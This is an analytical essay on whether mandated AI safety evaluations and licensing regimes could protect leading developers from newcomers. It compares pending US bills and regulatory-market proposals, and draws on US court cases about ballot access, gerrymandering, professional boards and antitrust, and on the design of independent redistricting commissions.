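| Design | Who sets the standard | Who evaluates | Who picks the evaluator |
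|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Congress sets the goal, and assessors propose the tests | A licensed private organisation | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government staff inside the company | The government |
| Regulatory markets | The government sets the required outcome, and private regulators choose the methods | A licensed private regulator | The regulated company |

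Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would need a federal licence. It would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its sources of funding and submit its proposed tests for approval. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

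Several provisions offset the developer's freedom to choose its own IVO. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as inspectors repeated measurements in Gujarat. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would attract more of them into the market and give them less reason to be careful.

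Loss of the licence would therefore be the main punishment, but an official may hesitate to revoke one if only three organisations are licensed. Similarly, American prosecutors decided in 2005 not to indict the accounting firm KPMG, partly because the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 had reduced the five largest accounting firms to four and they feared losing another. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. The GAO's first report would be due a year after enactment, only six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so it might have few IVOs to study.

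The bill's safety standard could also favor leaders. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's precautions are good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A leader with a billion users can claim larger benefits than a follower with ten million, and so might justify a larger risk. More users can also mean more misuse, but an IVO that weighed benefits and misuse differently for different companies would be making a political choice with little guidance from Congress.

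The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem of paid auditors by using the government's own staff. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before release or internal use. The models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

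Government staff don't need a developer's repeat business, but working inside a company can make them sympathetic to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that the examiners it stationed at large banks were too deferential to the bankers. The leaders would also already have evaluators on site, while a newcomer might have to wait for the government to hire some.

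Politicians can put pressure on evaluators too. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence. A president who favoured one company, or disliked another, could influence tests that decide which models reach the market.

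Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, the government could limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how fast its inputs such as computing grow. This power has little to do with testing, but it could be the part of the Act that affects competition most. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some measure of ability, a follower scores 80, and the government limits both to 10% growth a year. After three years they score 133 and 106, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 27. If the limit applied only to developers at the frontier, the follower could catch up while the most advanced models still improved slowly. The safety case for a limit is also strongest at the frontier, because nobody has experience with more advanced models.

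Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and could work in many countries by obtaining a licence in each. Hadfield and Clark want to avoid relying on governments that lack technical skill or companies that lack democratic authority.

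Private regulators could help newcomers considerably by spreading the cost of developing tests. If a regulator spends $10 million developing a test and sells it to 20 companies, each pays $500,000 instead of the $10 million it would spend developing its own. A regulator could also specialise in small developers or open-weight models. But companies would choose their regulators, and a regulator that earned most of its income from three leaders would have good reason to please those leaders.

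Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits of results to keep regulators honest, which works better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose a good regulator keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and a careless one lets it reach 1%. If each has five clients for ten years, the good regulator has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophes and the careless one has a 61% chance. A government that looked only at results would usually renew both licences. For catastrophic risks, it would also have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance.

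### How the mandates fare under the lockup test

The SI Force's commitments look worst when judged by who shaped the rule, because the six companies will also choose their own auditors. Congress has consulted a wider group. In *What They're Saying* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan), supporters of the July FRONTIER Act describe seven weeks of revisions after criticism from outside groups. These supporters include Fathom, which promotes a market of independent verifiers, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Organisations that want more auditing also have an interest in the rule, and the first licensed auditors could later ask for tougher licensing to keep out new ones.

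Anthropic's draft had less success. It would have let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. Most of the criticism concerned safety, and a weaker power to block models would help newcomers as well as Anthropic.

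Under current plans, mandatory evaluations would cost leaders more than newcomers, in dollars and usually as a share of revenue, because the laws exempt most newcomers. The burden could shift toward newcomers if several governments required separate evaluations. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models, though Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that it will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January. If five governments each required a $5 million evaluation, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on tests that largely repeat one another. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments recognise one another's tests, which would protect the public equally well wherever the standards matched.

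Evaluations measure danger more directly than thresholds do, because an evaluator can observe what a model does. Testing under the SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since it happens before companies use models internally. The public learns less from a yearly audit of whether a company followed its own safety framework, because the company can pass by following a weak one. The cost to newcomers would be easiest to defend if the government published tests that any developer could run cheaply, kept some questions secret to prevent cheating, and reserved expensive human trials for models that did badly.

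Outsiders would have some trouble proving that an evaluation was unfair. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version of an IVO's report. Federal and state officials could challenge excessive cuts, but a rival or a university researcher could not, and freedom-of-information law would not apply to the government's copies. A startup that suspected its auditor of using a harsher standard than the leaders' auditors would have to rely on what the leaders had chosen to publish.

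## How have courts dealt with rules that protect incumbents?

A startup that can't get a fair evaluation, or any at all, may have to go to court, as excluded politicians have done since the 1960s. American judges have helped those politicians most readily when someone could count the harm, and least readily when lawmakers could give a respectable reason for the rule. AI safety rules have a strong reason of this kind, because they are meant to prevent a catastrophe.

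### Rules that a judge can check by counting

In *Baker v. Carr* the Supreme Court decided only that judges could hear complaints about unequal districts. It gave them a standard two years later in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), a case from Alabama, where about a quarter of the population could elect a majority of either chamber. The Court required legislative districts of roughly equal population, and later decisions set a numerical test. Judges divide the population gap between the largest and smallest districts by the average district population. If the average state legislative district has 100,000 people, the largest 104,000 and the smallest 95,000, the gap is 9%. Courts normally accept a gap below 10%, and the state has to justify a larger one.

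Legislators could hardly dispute a headcount, but giving districts equal populations doesn't prevent gerrymandering. Both the even map and the safe map of the ten-district state would pass that test. Issacharoff adds that the unequal districts were easier cases because a minority of voters had control. When a majority that won power fairly changes the rules to keep it, judges have to distinguish the normal benefits of winning from an unfair obstacle.

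Ohio's ballot rules favored the Republicans and Democrats over new parties. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed them in *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968). Supporters of George Wallace, a former governor of Alabama running for president, had formed a new party and collected over 450,000 signatures in six months. Ohio required 433,100, or 15% of the votes in the last election for governor, but the deadline was 7 February, when the party was only weeks old. The Republicans and Democrats needed no signatures if they had won 10% of the vote for governor.

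Ohio said its rules kept politics stable by promoting a two-party system. The Court answered that the rules favoured "two particular parties". Ohio also feared that a long ballot would confuse voters. The Court noted that 42 states had lighter rules, requiring new parties to collect signatures from 1% of voters or fewer, and had seen no significant problem. It struck Ohio's rules down.

Three years later, in *Jenness v. Fortson* (1971), the Court unanimously upheld a 5% requirement in Georgia. It compared the two states' rules as a whole.

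| | Ohio, 1968 | Georgia, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 15% of votes cast for governor | 5% of registered voters |
| Deadline | Early February | June |
| Independent candidates | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Write-in votes | Not allowed | Allowed |
| New party must organise a primary | Yes | No |

The Court concluded that Georgia's rules, unlike Ohio's, did not "freeze the political *status quo*". It noted that a candidate for governor in 1966 and a candidate for president in 1968 had both qualified by petition and then won the most votes in Georgia. But the first was a Republican and the second was Wallace. Their success showed that a national party and a famous politician could get on the ballot, but it was not good evidence about an unknown challenger. In the same way, Google's progress in AI shows only what a very rich company can do.

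Georgia's later record suggests that the Court was too optimistic. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written on behalf of the state's Libertarian Party, Sells (2022) said that no third-party candidate for the U.S. House had got on the ballot since Georgia introduced the 5% rule in 1943. About 20 had tried in the previous 20 years. To contest all fourteen seats in 2022, the party would have needed at least 360,572 valid signatures, an average of 25,755 per seat. It needed no signatures to run for governor, because Georgia had relaxed its rules for statewide offices.

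The source is one side's brief, but the appeals court that heard the case accepted that no such candidate had ever qualified. It still upheld the rule, partly because an independent candidate for district attorney had recently met the 5% requirement, which meant 3,526 signatures. Yet in 2016 another federal judge had found that Georgia's 1% requirement for presidential candidates was a severe burden and replaced it with 7,500 signatures, according to a ruling quoted on Election Law Blog. According to the same ruling, *Jenness* used a less demanding test than the one courts adopted later.

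### Weighing a rule's burden against its purpose

The later test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983). John Anderson, a Republican congressman, announced on 24 April 1980 that he would run for president as an independent. His supporters submitted about 14,500 signatures in Ohio, nearly three times the minimum, but the filing deadline had passed on 20 March, 229 days before the election.

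The Court first asked how heavy the burden was and who bore it. An independent had to decide whether to run by March, while the main parties could wait until August to choose their candidates and could adapt to events in the meantime. It was also hard to interest volunteers, donors and reporters so early. The Court added in a footnote, citing Ely's book, that small parties and independents are poorly represented in state legislatures, which may justify closer scrutiny.

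The Court then asked whether each of the state's reasons made the burden necessary. Ohio said voters needed time to learn about candidates, but the Court doubted that this took seven months, especially since Ohio would list a major party's nominee who had never campaigned there. Ohio also said it treated everyone alike because candidates in party primaries faced the same deadline, but the parties' eventual nominees would appear on the November ballot even if they had missed it. The last reason, political stability, amounted to protecting the existing parties from competition, and the Court gave it no weight. The Court ruled against Ohio by five votes to four.

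In *Burdick v. Takushi* (1992, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court said the strictness of the test depends on how heavily an election law burdens voters' rights. A law that imposes a severe burden must be narrowly drawn and have a compelling reason behind it. A law that imposes a reasonable burden and doesn't discriminate needs only an important reason, which a state can nearly always supply. The result depends heavily on how a judge first classifies the burden.

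Judges can disagree about how much an election rule burdens voters, as they did over Hawaii's ban on write-in votes. The majority called the burden slight because an independent needed only 15 to 25 signatures to enter the primary, and it accepted Hawaii's reasons for the ban. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, looked at what happened in elections. A third of the state's legislative contests in 1986 had only one candidate. Voters who wanted to support an independent in the primary also had to give up their vote in the Democratic primary, which decided most offices. In 1990, more than a quarter of voters left the ballot blank in uncontested legislative races. Kennedy's evidence was better, because letting independents enter the primary easily doesn't make an election open if hardly any of them can win.

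Ohio State University's *The Anderson-Burdick Doctrine* reports that lower-court judges apply the test in considerably different ways. Its questions are still useful and transfer easily to AI. Suppose a state made new developers announce a model twelve months before release but required only one month's notice from companies with a model already on sale. The burden would be heavy and fall on newcomers. The state might say it needed time to prepare for new dangers, but an established company's new model could be just as dangerous, so that reason wouldn't explain the different notice periods. Requiring three months' notice from everyone might serve the state's purpose better.

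But a court probably wouldn't ask those questions about AI rules, because the test protects the right to vote and to organise politically, and companies have no comparable right to sell a model. Developers of open-weight models might argue that publishing weights is speech, since a federal appeals court decided in 2000 that encryption source code is speech. That argument is uncertain because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and people can't read weights in the same way.

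Courts elsewhere have sometimes looked more closely at who benefits from such rules. *The Constitutionalization of Democratic Politics* (Pildes 2004) mentions a 1992 decision in which Australia's High Court struck down a ban on paid political broadcasting, even though the country has no bill of rights. The government had defended the ban as a way to reduce corruption, which is a legitimate aim, but the law replaced the advertisements with free airtime and reserved 90% of it for parties already in parliament.

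### Where federal judges stopped looking

In *Timmons v. Twin Cities Area New Party* (1997), the Supreme Court let Minnesota bar candidates from running for two parties at once. A small party had wanted to nominate a state legislator who was already running as a Democrat, and neither the legislator nor the Democrats had objected. Issacharoff calls such joint nominations the most successful third-party strategy in American history. The Court said states may favour a two-party system through reasonable rules but may not completely insulate the two parties from competition. It didn't require Minnesota to prove that joint nominations caused any harm.

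In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court went further and closed the federal courts to complaints about partisan gerrymandering. The partisan intent was clear, since a North Carolina legislator in charge of the map had said he proposed ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones because he didn't think eleven and two was possible. But five of the nine justices concluded that the Constitution gives judges no standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much. Hasen and Cain had raised the same difficulty about competition. The majority suggested that state courts, among others, could address partisan gerrymandering.

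Some state courts have struck down election maps that favored the party that drew them. In early 2022, North Carolina's supreme court, which had a Democratic majority, struck down the Republican legislature's new maps under the state constitution. Judges imposed a congressional map for that November's election, and each party won seven of the state's fourteen seats. In the same election, voters gave Republicans a majority on the court, and five months later the new majority reversed the ruling. The legislature drew another map, and Republicans won ten seats in 2024. New York's highest court struck down a Democratic map in 2022, while Kansas's supreme court decided that it had no standard for judging claims of partisan gerrymandering. The federal Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that state courts may review congressional maps under state constitutions, but many state judges owe their jobs to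 the same voters and parties as the legislators.

Race remained a ground for challenging a map in federal court, but the Supreme Court narrowed it considerably in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that people who say a map weakens minority votes must now point to evidence strongly suggesting intentional racial discrimination, and that they lose if partisan advantage could also explain the map. They must also show that an alternative map would meet the state's lawful aims, which the Court says include protecting incumbents, so a state can now cite that aim in defending its map. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that when there is no obvious evidence of a racial motive, a state need only announce that its aim was partisan.

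### Dentists, monks and home nurses

Business cases are closer to AI than election cases are, because the excluded party wants customers instead of votes. The best precedent for a challenger is a case about teeth whitening in North Carolina. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. Dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm.

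The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle". From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many with warnings that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls evict the whiteners, and the cheaper competitors stopped offering the service. State law didn't specify that whitening was dentistry, and the board never made a formal rule, which independent officials would have had to review.

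The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board. American states are immune from federal antitrust law when they choose to restrict competition, and the board claimed the same immunity. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015, text on FindLaw). It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises how the board does so. The supervisor can't be active in the market, and must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and actually decide whether to do so.

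The Court relied on the risk that people confuse their own interests with the public's, so it did not have to find that the dentists acted in bad faith. Issacharoff would similarly judge a district map by who drew it. Losing immunity did not automatically make the board liable. The FTC also rejected the board's safety defence, because it found extensive evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe.

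Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called this a crude test for capture. He asked how many dentists amount to control, and whether a dentist who stops practising while on the board still counts. An industry can also capture a regulator without holding any seats. A board of accountants might be less biased, but it would know little about dentistry. AI regulators face the same shortage of independent experts. The majority answered that experts may still serve if somebody outside the trade checks their decisions. That is sensible as long as the reviewer understands enough to disagree with them.

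An excluded business can also argue that a law serves no public purpose. In Louisiana, the Benedictine monks of Saint Joseph Abbey made caskets to support themselves. State law allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, and only from funeral homes, so the monks would have had to build a funeral parlour with embalming equipment. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a federal appeals court held that protecting a favoured industry is not by itself a legitimate purpose. It also found that the law protected neither buyers nor public health. Louisiana didn't require a casket for burial, and residents could make their own or buy one from another state.

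Another appeals court had upheld a very similar casket law from Oklahoma in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). It reasoned that states hand out economic favours all the time and that the Constitution generally does not forbid this. The Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement.

*Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022) shows that the principle from the monks' case does little to help challengers when a state can offer any other reason for its law. Two men wanted to start a home nursing agency for Nepali speakers in Louisville, Kentucky, but the state refused them a certificate of need, a permission that many states also require for new hospitals. The appeals court had previously rejected pure protection of an industry as a public purpose, and it doubted that the law was wise. It still upheld the law because legislators could have believed that fewer agencies would mean lower costs or better care.

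The outcome of a challenge to a rule that protects incumbents can depend on the legal claim, as two teeth-whitening cases decided in 2015 show. North Carolina's dental board lost an antitrust case, while a Connecticut whitening business lost a constitutional challenge to a state rule that allowed only dentists to shine a whitening lamp at a customer's mouth. The court in the Connecticut case found some evidence that the lamps could do harm, and therefore a rational basis for the rule, although customers could legally hold the same lamp themselves.

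### What could an excluded AI developer plead?

The dental case would help a newcomer most if leading companies had seats on the body that excluded it. Suppose a state created an AI licensing board of nine people, five of them employees of frontier developers, and the board ordered a startup to withdraw its model. If the state did not actively supervise the board, the startup could bring an antitrust claim. The claim wouldn't work against a law that the legislature passed itself, because that would be the state's own act.

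The startup also couldn't sue the leaders merely for lobbying. Railways once ran a publicity campaign against truckers and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks, which kept a limit similar to those Stigler studied. The Supreme Court decided in 1961 that antitrust law doesn't forbid asking the government for an anticompetitive rule, even for selfish reasons.

Companies get less protection from antitrust law when they influence private standards than when they lobby governments. In 1980, American steel companies feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The association's code mattered because many governments copied it into law. The companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic pipes were rejected by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988),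 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied because the companies had voted on a private standard in which they had a financial interest. Leading AI companies would risk antitrust liability too if they packed a standards committee to keep out a cheaper safety test.

The commitments that six companies made to the White House's task force are harder to challenge, since an agreement to hire auditors excludes nobody. An agreement to deny chips or cloud services to any developer without such an audit would be easier to challenge, because it would exclude developers. Encouragement from officials wouldn't excuse it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal government approval was no defence for oil companies that had fixed prices.

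Administrative law is the better way to challenge a federal agency's rule or its refusal of a licence. A judge can cancel a decision that the agency failed to explain. In 1981 the government dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers were choosing belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court sent the decision back in 1983, partly because the agency hadn't considered simply requiring airbags. An AI agency that demanded a $5 million human trial without considering a $100,000 automated test with equally good results could be challenged on the same ground. But administrative law can't be used to challenge statutes, and Congress can exempt a whole field from review, as it largely has for export controls.

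Equal protection, the constitutional rule against arbitrary distinctions, applies to statutes, so a startup could complain that a law treats it worse than a leader with an equally dangerous model. In business cases, though, judges accept any plausible reason for a distinction, even one the legislature never considered, and the challenger has to refute every such reason. Judges also let legislators address a problem in stages. The FRONTIER Act's odd tiers, under which a company with $20 billion in revenue can escape duties that apply to a rival with less revenue, would almost certainly survive a challenge.

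Developers could also challenge state laws under the commerce clause, which stops states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states. The frontier laws in California and New York apply wherever a developer is based, and many of the companies burdened by California's law are Californian. Courts can still strike down a law that doesn't discriminate if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but challengers seldom win on that ground. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who had to change their methods were in other states.

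This route would work better against a state that favoured local evaluators. Madison, Wisconsin, banned the sale of milk unless a plant within five miles of the city centre had pasteurised it. The city said this let its inspectors protect public health. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1951 because Madison could have charged distant plants for inspection or relied on federal ratings. If Illinois accepted AI evaluations only from firms in Illinois, a startup that had already passed in California could cite this case to challenge the rule. Moonshot couldn't use it against a ban that Congress had passed, because the Commerce Clause gives Congress power over foreign trade.

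### Why safety usually wins, and what could change that

*Carolene Products*, the decision that inspired Ely's theory, also shows why courts tend to defer to legislatures. The case was about "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. Congress had banned interstate shipments of it, saying that it endangered health and deceived buyers. Dairy farmers, who sold butterfat, supported the ban. The Court upheld it because legislators had a rational basis for it, and the closer scrutiny described in the decision's famous footnote didn't extend to such laws. An AI company excluded on safety grounds is in the same position as the company that sold filled milk.

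Judges have good reasons for such restraint. They know less than regulators about dangerous technology, and wrongly allowing a model onto the market could do more harm than wrongly keeping one off it. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Forecasts about what an untested AI model might do fit that description well.

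Evidence can still overcome this deference, most easily when the dispute is about an agency's decision. Suppose a regulator refuses to let a follower release a closed model. The follower's best evidence would be that its model scored no higher than a leader's approved model on the regulator's own tests for dangerous abilities, and that its safeguards held up equally well. The regulator would then have to explain why it treated the two models differently. Letters from competitors complaining about the follower's prices rather than about danger would also help, as similar complaints did in the dental case. The follower should submit all this before the agency decides, because judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had.

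The experience of places with lighter rules is weaker evidence for AI than it was in *Williams*. There, 42 states held elections under low signature requirements, so any serious confusion would have shown up. But an AI catastrophe may be so rare that a lightly regulated country could avoid one for years by luck. Judges could learn more from controlled tests, or from the record of common harms such as fraud and minor cyberattacks.

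*Carolene Products* also allowed a challenger to show that the facts behind a law no longer existed. The maker of Milnot, a brand of filled milk, did so in 1972. A federal judge in Illinois found that the 49-year-old ban on filled milk had become irrational because shops could freely sell very similar products. An AI developer could make the same argument about a compute threshold once models below it had become more dangerous than many above it, but a court might answer that Congress should update the threshold.

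A court victory may do little good if it comes too late. The Supreme Court decided Wallace's case eight days after hearing it, in time for the 1968 election. Anderson didn't win his case until 1983, but a trial judge had put him on Ohio's ballot in 1980, where he won 5.9% of the vote. A startup would need a similar temporary order, and judges weigh the public interest before granting one. They would be reluctant to order the release of a model that a safety agency considered dangerous, especially an open-weight one. Without such an order, the startup might wait as long as the teeth whiteners, who received their first letters in 2006 and won in the Supreme Court in 2015.

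## What have independent commissions achieved, and how have politicians got round them?

An independent commission keeps incumbents from writing self-serving rules, while a court can only strike such rules down after they are written. Several American states have given commissions the job of drawing electoral districts, and their record is a good test of Persily's doubt that nonpartisan redistricting could ever work.

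### How California and Michigan choose their mapmakers

California's voters created the Citizens Redistricting Commission in 2008, seven years after the state's politicians drew themselves safe seats, and in 2010 they gave it the job of drawing congressional districts too. The rules, reproduced in Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019), exclude anyone who in the past ten years has run for state or federal office, worked for a party or campaign, lobbied, or given a candidate $2,000 or more in a year. They also exclude anyone whose close relative has done any of these things. Members can't hold elected office for ten years after joining or lobby for five, so they can't draw a friendly district and then run in it.

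Michigan's voters approved a similar commission in 2018. Its rules are in the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*.

| | California | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 from each main party, 4 from neither | 4 from each main party, 5 from neither |
| Period of past political work that disqualifies | 10 years | 6 years |
| Final pool | 60 applicants, chosen by three auditors | 200 applicants, drawn by lot |
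| Strikes by party leaders in the legislature | Up to 24 | Up to 20 |
| Final choice | A lottery picks 8, who choose the other 6 | A lottery picks all 13 |
| Votes needed for a map | 9, including 3 from each group | 7, including 2 from each group |
| If members can't agree | Experts appointed by a court draw the map | Members rank one another's maps, and a lottery may decide |

A strike lets a party leader remove an applicant but not appoint one. Suppose a party gets one secret ally into California's pool of 20 Democrats. Even if the leaders use all eight of their strikes in that pool on other people, the ally has only a 25% chance of being among the three Democrats drawn by lot. Michigan also mails applications to at least 10,000 randomly chosen voters and reserves half of each pool for people who respond, so a party can't fill the pools with its own volunteers.

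The voting rules guard against both domination by one party and a deal between the two. In California, the Democrats and the unaffiliated members together have nine votes, but they cannot approve a map without three Republicans. The two main parties together have ten votes and still need three unaffiliated members, so a bipartisan map like the one from 2001 would need support from outside both parties. The Federal Election Commission lacks this safeguard because the four votes it needs for a decision can all come from the two parties.

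Both states rank the criteria for a map, so members know which takes priority when two conflict. Equal population and federal voting rights law come first. California then puts keeping cities and communities together above making districts compact, and forbids members to consider where an incumbent lives. Michigan adds a ban on giving either party a disproportionate advantage, ranks the ban above compactness, and requires members to test maps for such an advantage with accepted measures. California's approach relies on members ignoring politics, so it is less likely than Michigan's to catch a map that favours a party by accident. For example, if one party's voters cluster in cities, compact districts will give that party a few huge majorities and waste many of its votes.

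Michigan's commission must hold ten public hearings before it drafts any maps and five more on its drafts, then allow 45 days for comment before a vote. It must also publish enough data for an outsider to reproduce its results. California's members may not discuss the maps with outsiders except at public hearings. But openness doesn't help much if members can't tell whom a speaker represents. ProPublica reported in 2011 that Democratic members of Congress had organised supposedly local groups to ask California's commission for districts that suited them.

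In some states, politicians can also remove commissioners. In 2011 Arizona's governor, Jan Brewer, removed the head of the state's commission with the state senate's consent, but the state supreme court reinstated her within weeks. California's governor has a similar power, with the consent of two-thirds of the state senate. In Michigan, only fellow commissioners can remove a member for misconduct or neglect, and ten of the thirteen must agree. The state constitution also guarantees the commission a minimum budget. Before the 2018 vote, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan listed this independence as a drawback, because randomly chosen members answer only to one another.

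### Who appoints the commission, and who can overrule it

In the 2020 round of redistricting, legislatures drew the first congressional map in 29 states and commissions did so in 15 (McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues, 2024, *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*). But the body that draws the first map doesn't always have the final say. Downtown Publications (2019), a Michigan publisher, cites an earlier count in which only eight states gave a commission the main responsibility, six had commissions that advised the legislature, and two had backup commissions for when legislators couldn't agree.

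Politicians pick the members of some commissions that have real power. In New Jersey, party leaders appoint equal numbers of members, and a neutral member breaks ties. This protects the parties from each other but does little to protect voters from them.

Britain and Canada rely on officials instead of balancing party members on their commissions. Each Canadian province has a three-member commission, chaired by a judge whom the province's chief justice usually selects. Members of Parliament may object to its map, but the commission decides. British commissions' maps used to need Parliament's approval. In 1969 the home secretary, James Callaghan, presented the new boundaries and asked his own party to vote them down, so the 1970 election used the old ones. Since 2020 the commissions' final maps have taken effect without a vote in Parliament. The British case suggests that having a neutral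 commission draw the map isn't enough if incumbents can still reject it.

American legislatures rarely volunteer to give up redistricting, so many reforms have come from ballot initiatives. Arizona's voters created their commission this way in 2000. The legislature later sued, citing the federal Constitution, which says that the "Legislature" of each state shall regulate congressional elections. In *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the commission. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that "Legislature" covers a state's whole power to make laws, which Arizona's voters share. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a legislature is a representative body, and that the country had needed a constitutional amendment to let voters, instead of legislatures, choose senators. His reading fits the word more naturally,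 but it would have let incumbents keep a power that only they could give up. Four years later, in *Rucho*, Roberts cited commissions as a remedy for gerrymandering.

British Columbia went further and let ordinary citizens propose a new electoral system. In 2001 the provincial Liberals had won 77 of 79 seats with 57.6% of the vote. Their government then set up a Citizens' Assembly of a man and a woman from each district and two Indigenous members, all chosen by lot. The 160 citizens and their chair spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and holding hearings. They voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several. At a referendum in May 2005 the proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60%. A high threshold is defensible because it stops a narrow majority from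 rewriting electoral rules, but the incumbents had set this one, and their own 57.6% in 2001 would not have met it. In a second referendum in 2009 only 39% voted for the change.

### Do commissions draw better maps?

Commissions are hard to judge mainly because states choose whether to have one. States that allow ballot initiatives can adopt a commission against the legislature's wishes, and these states may differ from others in ways that also affect elections. The commissions also vary. McCartan and colleagues coded 87 state processes from the 2010 and 2020 rounds and found 58 different combinations of rules.

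To handle this variety, the researchers modelled each state's process as a game in which both parties try to get the most favourable map. Solving the game gives a score for how much freedom the process leaves a party that controls every political office involved. Michigan's reform cut its score from nearly 4, the highest observed, to zero. To separate gerrymandering from geography, the researchers compared each real map with computer-drawn maps that followed the state's rules but ignored party. They then checked whether maps improved more between the two rounds in states that had reformed than in similar states that hadn't.

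A reform as large as Michigan's brought a state's map about half a seat closer to the neutral ones, a meaningful amount given that gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats per state. The share of competitive seats rose from 25% to 38%, on a measure that counts an evenly divided district as a full seat and a 60–40 district as about a seventh of one. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly zero to one seat for the first and 24% to 51% for the second.

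Comparing changes over time removes the effects of lasting differences between states, but not the effects of other changes that came with the reform. In 2018, Michigan's voters approved the commission and elected a Democratic governor on the same day. She could have vetoed a Republican map, so the state's districts might have become fairer even without the commission. McCartan and colleagues adjust for party control of the mapmaking body and the state supreme court, but with only 87 cases the adjustment is rough. In their game, the parties also never cooperate to protect incumbents, which leaves out the political cartel that Issacharoff described.

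Their estimates for different designs are more useful to someone drafting a law. If every state adopted Michigan's system, they predict that Democrats would gain about 22 seats in the House of Representatives, because current maps and geography favour Republicans. Democrats would gain about 8 seats under Ohio's system and about 6 under New York's. In both states, politicians keep a veto or a role at a later stage. These predictions are hypothetical, but the gap between the designs is large.

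Simpler comparisons give mixed results. A study of House elections from 1972 to 2012, described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), found that races were 4% more likely to be competitive when someone other than the legislature had drawn the map. The difference appeared only in the later decades, when computers had made gerrymandering more precise. In California, the share of House races that were close rose from about 5% in the decade before the commission took over to about 15% in the years after. But the state also replaced its party primaries in 2012 with a single primary open to all candidates, which may explain part of the rise.

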